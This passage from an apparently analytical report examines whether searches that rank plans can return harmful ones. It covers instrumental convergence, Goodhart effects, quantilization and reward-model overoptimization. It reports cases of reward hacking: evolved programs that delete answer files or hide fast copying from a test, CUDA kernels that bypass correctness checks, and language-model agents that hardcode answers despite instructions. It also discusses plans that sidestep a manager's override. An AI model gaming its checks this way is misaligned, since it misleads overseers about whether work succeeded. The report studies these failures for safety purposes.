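In the same game, the result depends heavily on what the setting assigns values to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the setting assigns values to moves, at least four times as many settings favour some other move as favour the ladder, so the player usually dies. If it assigns values to the final screens, most settings favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure that assigns values to moves less worrying, and also less useful.

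Both sorts occur in the factory pipeline. The drafting model chooses each word largely by how well it fits the text so far, which is closer to rating moves. The scoring model ranks whole plans by projected profit, which is an outcome. Adding the scorer moves the pipeline closer to the case that worries the researchers who proved the theorem, whether or not anything executes the plan.

### Useful for a goal, or likely to be pursued

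Bostrom's thesis has two steps. The first is that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. Several philosophers have questioned the second step, or how strong the thesis is as a whole.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to argue that an agent with randomly picked desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to act to promote its survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as an obstacle whatever the goal, accepts this point about survival but argues that the other biases Gallow finds remain.

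For plans, the bias against leaving things to chance may be the most important of these. A manager who can cancel a project halfway through is a source of uncertainty. If a program ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed, a plan that works around her will tend to rank above one that waits for her approval, other things being equal. But the bias only makes such a plan more likely, and we can't tell from Gallow's result how much more likely it would be for a particular request.

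Whether a rational agent would keep its desires is more contested. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. This is compatible with the bias Gallow describes, because agents could tend to preserve their goals without being rationally required to. The argument also matters less for a printed plan, whose target stays the same unless somebody rewrites it.

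Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it means to promote a goal. One could say that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable, or if it fits the goal in some other sense. A propose-and-select loop avoids this difficulty in practice, because whatever raises the evaluator's score counts as promotion.

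David Thorstad's criticism is broader. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he criticized the theorems in particular. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI rests on a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that the leading defences of this claim don't establish it. He examines an informal argument from misalignment and the theorems, giving most attention to the model of Turner and colleagues.

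The plan version avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't have to show that a system will pursue whatever is useful. A search that ranks plans by usefulness will return the useful means whether or not any system is inclined to pursue them. But four of the six reward assignments favouring a fruit over a ghost is far from showing that a search would return a plan that overrides humanity. Defenders of the plan version still have to show that, for requests people will really make, plans that seize a great deal outrank plans that seize little.

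Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but suspects that it predicts little, since one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. For example, whether a company that holds cash has more power than one that holds land depends on what it plans to do next. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because someone who controls nearly everything is well placed to achieve nearly any goal. The premise about harmful plans is therefore most plausible where the search can find a workable route to such control. The theory gives much less guidance about modest requests, which fits Richard Ngo's complaint that Wentworth's argument would apply equally well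 to winning at chess.

### Drexler's condition

Drexler accepts the logic of instrumental convergence but disputes where it applies. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he stresses that Bostrom's thesis is about systems that act on final goals, meaning goals they have for their own sake. Drexler says the conclusion doesn't follow for a system that merely reasons about such goals. Evolution selected organisms for surviving and reproducing, while developers select a model's parameters for doing well at tasks, regardless of whether the model itself persists. He therefore expects capable systems to respond when someone gives them a task and otherwise to pursue nothing. He grants that language models can imitate the ambitions of the people whose writing they learned from, but he treats the plans a model writes as information that nobody is committed to carrying out.

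According to the plan version of the argument, a plan can include taking resources even if the system that wrote it has no use for them. A factory plan might include buying up the local water rights before anyone notices and signing contracts that make cancellation ruinous. The manager who follows these steps gets the water and can no longer cancel. Drexler's evidence is about which drives training produces, so it doesn't show how often the highest-scoring plans will include such steps.

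Nate Soares, commenting on Wentworth's dialogue, described how a plan could reintroduce a goal-directed system. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan for a long project in advance. A plan for a research programme would need a branch for every possible result of each experiment. If each experiment has ten possible results, twelve experiments in a row require a trillion branches. A shorter plan has to include an instruction like "do the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next", so something has to do that thinking while the plan is carried out.

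Soares concluded that a planner given a hard enough problem will fail, return a plan that relies on a reasoner working as events unfold, or require every new observation and return one hard-to-understand action at a time. If the plan relies on a reasoner, people have to make that reasoner safe. If the planner returns actions one by one, they have to make the planner itself safe, even if it is called an oracle.

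Other commenters tested this on chess, where a script for White has to anticipate Black's replies. One of them took a well-known opening and multiplied the frequencies of Black's expected replies, based partly on games by the champion Magnus Carlsen. He or she estimated that after six moves the game would still match the script only about 20% of the time. General advice, such as capturing towards the centre of the board, stays useful for longer. Soares agreed that a plan can be much shorter than a full list of moves without calling on a full reasoner. He also thought it plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer, but he knew of no act that looked as easy and would secure humanity's position against dangerous AI.

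If a plan tells people to build and run an autonomous reasoner with a goal of its own, Drexler's condition holds once they do. But people and systems with limited tasks could do the thinking instead, as in Drexler's architecture, where they revise the plan as reports come in. Soares's point about branches shows that someone or something must do this work, but not which arrangement a strong search would recommend.

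Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. Those who think dangerous agency is unavoidable must show that it arises in every sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only one design that avoids it. This helps him less against the plan version of the argument, because his own design includes powerful models that write plans. He would have to show that the plans they show people are mostly safe, or that people can recognize the ones that aren't.

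### Measuring a piece of wood

A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* questioned whether highly optimized outputs are dangerous at all. For example, measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision might require dangerous capabilities, but the output is a number on paper. On this view, the process of optimizing is dangerous, but most of its outputs are harmless.

The post's author accepted the example but explained it differently. In the author's view, a measurement is safe because it comes from a very limited domain, with little room for anything in it to be powerful. A dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram is harmless for the same reason. If someone asks instead for the shortest program that would get the wood measured when run, the domain includes everything a program can bring about, and the author would expect the best answer to be dangerous. The author thinks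 a book or a baseball would also be dangerous if optimized far enough, since a baseball with the greatest possible speed, for example, would emit radiation.

Counting bits supports the author's argument. If a ruler gives a length to the nearest millimetre and the measurement narrows it to a tenth of a nanometre, the measurement selects one reading out of 10 million. That is about 23 bits of selection, while choosing the best of 1,000 factory plans takes only about 10. The measurement involves more selection but is less dangerous, so the difference in danger must come from what the options are.

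The commenter replied that optimizing in a large domain should usually be fatal, because human life depends on many quantities staying within narrow bands, such as the oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses. A search that isn't specifically aimed at keeping them there will push some of them out. Even an ordinary-sounding target can do this, since holding the oxygen at exactly 21.45600% would take a world very unlike this one. The commenter wrote that, by default, we should expect a perfectly optimized world to be like a random draw from all the states the Earth could be in.

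This is Wentworth's argument applied to states of the world instead of plans, and it depends on the same uniform draw. It also assumes that the search continues until nothing scores higher. If the target is an oxygen level within half a percentage point of 21%, the air already meets it and nobody has to do anything.

The same applies to measuring the wood. If the search covers only readings from an existing instrument, more precision means reading it more carefully. If the search covers ways of getting a better instrument, the options include buying or seizing a laboratory.

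## What does hard selection do to an imperfect score?

Any search ranks its options by a score, and a proxy score is sometimes wrong. Choosing the option with the highest score favours good options, but also options that the score overrates. The mathematics is the same whether a program, a manager or a machine with its own goals chooses.

### The winner is usually overrated

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies companies that estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a company that believes it should expect the project to fall short by 0.85 on average.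 The shortfall shrinks as the projects' true values lie further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulations and found the same pattern.

Suppose that the true value of each factory draft is a standard normal number, and that the scoring error is another, independent of the first. The score is their sum. If the company keeps the best of 1,000 drafts, the winner will score about 4.6 on average but be worth only about 2.3. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and the scores are more spread out than that by a factor of √2, which gives 4.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from true value, so half of the winner's lead is real. In general, if value and error are independent, normal and average zero,

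expected true value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

A company that could see true values would have found a draft worth 3.24. Still, 2.3 is a good result, since only about 1 draft in 90 is worth at least that much. The best of a million drafts would score 6.9 and be worth 3.4. With errors of this kind, more selection always helps, although the gap between score and true value also grows.

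Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The company treats each estimate as evidence and pulls it back towards what it expected beforehand, which here means halving every score. The company still chooses the same draft, but has a more realistic idea of the factory's worth. The adjustment changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others, as the scores of very unusual plans probably are.

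### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors almost never occur under a bell curve. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the factory scores now contain an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x of at least 1. The error's variance is 0.75, slightly lower than before, but the results are very different.

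| Drafts | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 135 | 0.04 |

The chance that a draft's true value is above 9 is about 1 in 10¹⁹, while the chance that its error is above 9 is 1 in 729. A draft with a very high score is therefore almost certainly an ordinary draft with a large error, and as the company tries more drafts, the winner's true value gets closer to average.

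Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Let V be true value, X the error and V + X the score. As the threshold t rises, the expected true value of options scoring at least t falls back to the average of all options if four conditions hold:

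- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some power k greater than 1, tᵏ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

They also proved that, under different conditions, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit. This happens when V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors satisfy the last condition.

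The fourth condition in the list matters because, if a few plans are worth thousands of times as much as the rest, a very high score may well come from a very good plan.

"Catastrophic" is also a strong word for the theorem's outcome, which is only that selection gains nothing. The company has a million drafts to choose from and gets one no better than average. In the plan version of the argument, this would only waste computing time, unless the average draft is dangerous or the errors are larger for harmful drafts. The independence assumption rules out the second possibility.

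If a scorer's errors depend on the options' true values, light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection work. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer makes no errors on very good or very bad options but large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Almost all the very high scores then belong to mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the required score rises. It should approach 1, because the better mediocre options need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but in either case hard selection almost never finds the excellent options.

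Kwa and colleagues also looked at *reward models*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that the models can score new answers. One such model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for strange strings of text with extreme scores found only modest scores, though it could cover just a tiny part of the possible strings. These results suggest that errors in this kind of scorer are light-tailed. Projected profit may be different, since profits can be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents their result but can cause other trouble. For example, a stock-trading program with a capped score would count a ruinous loss as no worse than a large one.

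### One harmful draft in 10,000

The risk of choosing a harmful draft has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the distribution of errors. Let p be the chance that any one draft is harmful. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n drafts is, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(winner is harmful) ≤ P(at least one draft is harmful) ≤ n × p.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. With n = 10, the chance of selecting a harmful draft is at most 1 in 1,000, however badly the evaluator judges. With n = 100,000, the limit is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The company should expect about ten harmful drafts in the pile. If the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one is

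1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

An evaluator that always ranks harmful drafts highest will then almost certainly pick one. If an evaluator's scores are unrelated to harm, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 whatever n is, and if it marks harmful drafts down, the risk is lower. The maximum risk therefore depends on n, and the actual risk also depends on how the evaluator scores harmful drafts.

Each extra bit of selection doubles the limit, so about 13.3 bits are enough to raise it from 1 in 10,000 to certainty.

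The limit is only useful if the company knows p. To be 95% confident that p is no more than 1 in 10,000, the company would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen drafts and find none that were harmful. It would also have to be able to recognize a harmful draft.

Repeated rounds make p harder to know. In the second round, the model writes variations on the first round's winner, and these may be harmful far more often than fresh drafts. If that winner relied on a doubtful permit, most of its variations probably will too. The limit still holds, but it now has to be calculated by adding up each draft's own chance of being harmful, and measurements from the first round are no longer enough to determine those chances.

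### Choosing at random from the best

One way to reduce the risk is to stop requiring the best draft. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed *quantilization*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to maximizing. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

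If harmful actions have total probability p in the base distribution, the chance of picking one from the top fraction q is at most p/q, even if all of them land there. The same reasoning applies when some actions do more harm than others, provided that harm is never negative. Picking from the top 10% then has at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

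The price is performance. The table uses the earlier factory example with normal errors, and supposes that 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful.

| How the company picks | Average true value | Worst-case chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One draft at random | 0 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1% |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 9.5% |
| Best of 100,000 | 3.1 | Almost 100% |

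Picking at random from the top 10% instead of taking the best of 1,000 candidates gives up nearly half the value but cuts the worst-case risk by a factor of 95. The trade looks good because value grows only roughly with the square root of log n, where n is the number of candidates, while the limit on risk grows with n.

Another advantage of a quantilizer is that its worst-case risk doesn't depend on how many drafts the company orders. A random pick from the top 10% has a worst-case risk of 0.1% whether there are 1,000 drafts or a million. In a best-of-n loop, the worst-case risk rises whenever someone raises n.

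MIRI's announcement says that quantilization is not a complete solution. It depends heavily on the base distribution, and it does badly in repeated games. Picking from the top 10% can make a decision up to 10 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so after 20 such decisions in a row, a particular sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but it requires someone to write whole plans.

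For this report's argument, the bigger problem with limited selection is that it protects less on hard tasks. Suppose only one draft in a million would cure a cancer. A random pick from the top 10% will then nearly always fail. To have a good chance of success, the search must select down to about one in a million, which raises the worst-case risk to about a million times p. The limit gives real protection only if harmful drafts are much rarer than drafts that work. Wentworth claims that the harmful plans on his list of cancer plans are more common than the ones that work. Limited selection could still help a great deal, but not if the same is true of the drafts a proposer actually writes.

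### Two ways of pushing one score too far

The founding experiment on this subject comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They wanted to measure how real quality changes as a system optimizes a proxy for it. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They could then optimize the proxy score and measure how the gold score changed.

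They optimized for the score in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning adjusts it step by step so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Similarly, the factory could order more drafts or train the drafting model on the drafts' scores.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

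KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula above by giving each possible answer a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the best-of-n answers. The average of log u for these answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n). With natural logarithms, the best of 1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 from the original model, or 8.5 bits. This is a little less than the 9.97 bits from counting options, because the best of 1,000 answers isn't always in the top thousandth of everything the model might have written.

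Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a loop did best with 19 drafts, choosing from about 8,100 would be no better than taking a single draft. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000.

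Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same result. Gao and colleagues concluded that we can't use KL divergence to judge which of two methods has optimized more. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This comparison covers only two model sizes, so it is weak evidence.

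The fall in true value matters more than the gap between the winner's score and its true value. Independent normal errors would produce that gap, but they could never make the true value go down. Gao and colleagues think the proxies failed on answers unlike those they had been trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and hard selection would return answers far longer than anyone wants. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the fall to errors that depend on true value, though they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's models.

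The best-of-n half of the experiment is more relevant to the dispute over tools and agents. Nobody trained the language model to pursue the proxy score, and nothing acted on its answers, but selecting among them by that score still made the results worse past a certain point. However, "worse" here only means that another model gave them lower scores. Gao and colleagues also said that their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

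### More feedback and more cautious picking

Later work suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to one training method. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality and found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods well too. (A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.)

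An obvious remedy is to collect more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. They also worked out a theory for an idealized case. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

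√min(log M, K).

Selection beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and may do damage. Since K for best-of-n is close to log n, the number of drafts worth trying grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of relevant comparisons. The attainable gain grows much more slowly. In the formula, squaring the number of comparisons from 600 to 360,000 raises it by only about 41%. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, though for the smallest proxies plain log M fitted nearly as well. The theory also assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and normal, so it doesn't account for rare disasters.

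Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. In Gao's experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it may not work at all. For example, suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, and the trained model behaves like the original except that one answer in a million has an error above a trillion. Its average score rises by at least a million, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00007. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a model always exists if the scores are heavy-tailed, though ordinary training may not find it.

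Other remedies change how the loop picks its winner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n runs into this problem once n is large enough. It also surveys remedies that have had varying success, such as combining several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that the problem comes from answers unlike those the reward model has seen, and applies pessimism, which means trusting a score less where it is uncertain. In its tests, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while the pessimistic version kept improving. Pessimism is close to what Smith and Winkler recommended for companies in 2006, applied to scores of unequal reliability.

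Caution can reject good plans in the tasks that worry Yudkowsky, where a plan is useful because nobody would have thought of it. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes an earlier method for rejecting answers that were truly better but slightly unfamiliar. Its own version makes this mistake less, but a plan to cure cancer may have to be very unfamiliar.

There is also evidence from robots, where the candidates are movements instead of text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. As n grew, the loop increasingly chose movements whose scores were too optimistic. The paper then tried *soft* best-of-n with 75 candidates, which picks each one with a probability proportional to

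exp(β × score).

Here β is a setting, unrelated to Gao's β. A low β makes the choice nearly random, and a very high β gives ordinary best-of-n. No value was best at both finishing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the remedy modest.

### From lower value to catastrophe

None of these experiments produced anything worse than poor answers or clumsy robots. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) looks for conditions under which maximizing a proxy is much worse than doing nothing useful. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and a system that knows its environment picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. The paper compares this system with one that knows nothing and acts at random. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and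 lies there, which is useless but safe, while a very capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to raise that score.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × D

bits of information about the designer's preferences. D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The number a is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. If a is one in a million, the designer needs something like a million safe outcomes on the list, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

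The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad can't infer anything about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value. They then argue that a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running as it does today", which can be reached in almost every environment. But a group that broad would include outcomes in which something else had gone badly wrong, so its members wouldn't all have the same value.

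They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Even with very little information about what the designer wants, there is some proxy that, when optimized by some limited amount, gives a better result than not optimizing. The theorem gives no method for finding that amount, but it fits the rise and fall in Gao's curves.

It is still an open question how likely a catastrophe is. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also derives conditions under which catastrophe is possible, but states that its probability can't be derived without an assumption about which proxies developers are likely to end up with. Assuming that simpler proxies are more likely doesn't settle the question, because the choice of language for measuring simplicity can make the probability arbitrarily high or low.

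Selection alone can therefore make a rare harmful draft the chosen plan, even with no agent in the system. In the factory, whether this happens depends on how wrong the scorer is about its highest-scoring drafts, how often the proposer writes harmful ones, and how many drafts the company orders. The company can choose the number of drafts, but it has to measure the other two factors, and both measurements depend most on the drafts it has seen least often.

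## Have searches with no agent in them gone wrong in practice?

Researchers have run propose-and-select loops for more than thirty years, and many of these loops contained nothing that could count as an agent. They have repeatedly returned results that scored very well but were useless for their purpose. They have also produced working code and new mathematics, mostly where the evaluator could check exactly what people wanted.

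### Evolved programs

The oldest cases come from *digital evolution*. A researcher scores a population of programs or designs, copies the best ones with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for many generations. Nothing in the loop understands the task or looks ahead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose results surprised them. Often the researchers had scored something other than what they meant to.

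| What the researchers scored | What the loop returned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of simulated creatures over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Karl Sims let each body settle before measuring its speed |
| How high a creature lifted its lowest block | A heavy head on a long pole, which somersaulted without jumping | The researcher watched the creatures move and saw the trick |
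| Whether a sorting program's output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Researchers tightened the tests or ruled out such behaviour |
| Low energy in an arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space | Physicists patched their model, got another impossible result and ended the collaboration |
| How well underground rock layers explained recorded echoes | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert in seismic data rejected them on sight |

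We can't estimate from these stories how often such loops fail, because Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions to a call for anecdotes. About half of their categories concern pleasant surprises, such as solutions better than anyone had expected.

The sorting program came from tests of GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for faulty software. In another GenProg experiment, programs scored well if their output was close to the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations many perfect solutions appeared at once, but the researchers read them and found that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks to it and its peers when there was nothing left to compare. Unlike a plan on paper, this candidate could delete files, because the loop scored each program by running it on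 the computer before anybody had approved it.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. In the simulator, forces too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so a controller that applied an enormous force was scored as perfectly gentle.

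On a real ship, that controller would probably have wrecked the aircraft and killed the pilot. This is a small example of the plan version of the argument, because a harmful design got the top score even though no part of the system was aiming for harm. But Feldt noticed the problem because the score was too good to be true. That clue is weaker on an unsolved problem, because people don't know what a believable score looks like.

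Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the worry about plans with well-hidden faults. He wanted to stop the small self-copying programs he was studying from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the surviving mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs.

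Ofria switched to random inputs, which helped only partly. Some mutants now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors. His test had removed only the fast copiers it could detect, which left mutants that seemed to be deceiving an inspector, though they were far too simple to have any idea of one.

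### The AI CUDA Engineer

Loops built on language models have failed in similar ways. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes *kernels*, the small programs that graphics chips run to do AI calculations. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe how it worked. Language models first translated a standard program into a kernel. The loop then asked several models for batches of four new versions, showing them up to five earlier correct kernels in order from slowest to fastest. The evaluator ran each version, compared its output with that of the standard program, and timed it. The score was the speedup:

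speedup = running time of the standard program / running time of the kernel.

Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52x, and a few tasks had speedups of 50x or more. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user looked through the kernels and found that some had never passed a genuine check. Sakana issued a correction within four days of its report. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

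Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the set of tasks that Sakana used, lists a common exploit of this type. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that the evaluator has used before. If the correct answer is still there, the kernel passes and is extremely fast.

In September Sakana published a fuller account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It reports that a newer version of the loop, run on 200 of the tasks, got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when flawed tasks were left out. It lists nearly 90 flawed tasks, two of which show that a score can be misleading even when the checker is right.

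One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its main diagonal. The diagonal matrix only rescales each row of the other matrix, so if it has N rows and the other has M columns, the product takes N × M multiplications. The standard program did a full matrix multiplication, which takes N × N × M, so a kernel that used the shortcut was 51 times faster. The other task ended with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the answer was always 1, whatever the input. The loop returned a kernel with the 1 written in, and it ran 124 times faster than the standard program.

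Both answers were correct. The score measured speed relative to a particular program on a particular task, while the company wanted kernels that would speed up real AI work. Lange and colleagues built a new test set with more varied inputs and starting conditions, and several ways of measuring time. The loop still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on this set. The researchers tried other input sizes and found that some kernels were fast only at the size used during the search.

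*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later reviewed 59 problems in Sakana's public archive, which had a kernel marked correct for 57 of them. A language model checked the kernels for each problem from fastest to slowest until it accepted one. It accepted a kernel for 52 of the 57 problems, with an average speedup of 1.13, and rejected 398 kernels, an unknown share of them from the five problems where nothing passed. The model can make mistakes, and it rejected some working kernels only because they called existing library code. Even so, the loop usually found a sound kernel, though often not the one with the highest score.

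The same study tested newer models in its own systems, which are weaker examples of a search without an agent because they are agents that make up to 40 attempts at each problem and learn from the results. With the strongest model, GPT-5.2, one system's average speedup was 5.34 before reviewers removed the kernels that gamed the test, and 2.85 afterwards. The reviewers flagged fixed or stored answers more than 100 times in each version of the system that used GPT-5.2, but rarely with weaker models. Gao and colleagues had found no such increase with model size, though on a different kind of task.

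Once one attempt contained an exploit, later attempts on the same problem tended to keep it, like the doubtful permit in the factory example. Telling the model not to game the test did not reliably prevent this. With such instructions, gaming by GPT-5-mini fell in two versions of the system and rose in the other two. In one of those where it rose, flagged attempts went from 50 to 95.

### AlphaEvolve and exact checkers

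The best results from this kind of loop are in mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new versions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also reports the problems where it fell short.

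In one of the problems, space is a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side come back in on the other. A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want the smallest one. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve returned a recipe for sets of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8,

a slight improvement on the best earlier bound. For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points. There are 31 directions with 25 parallel lines in each, so a program can check the set by going through 775 lines. The result of this check doesn't depend on how anyone found the set. The recipe for all such primes needs a proof, and here a second AI system wrote one and a third turned it into a form that a proof checker could verify. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by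 hand.

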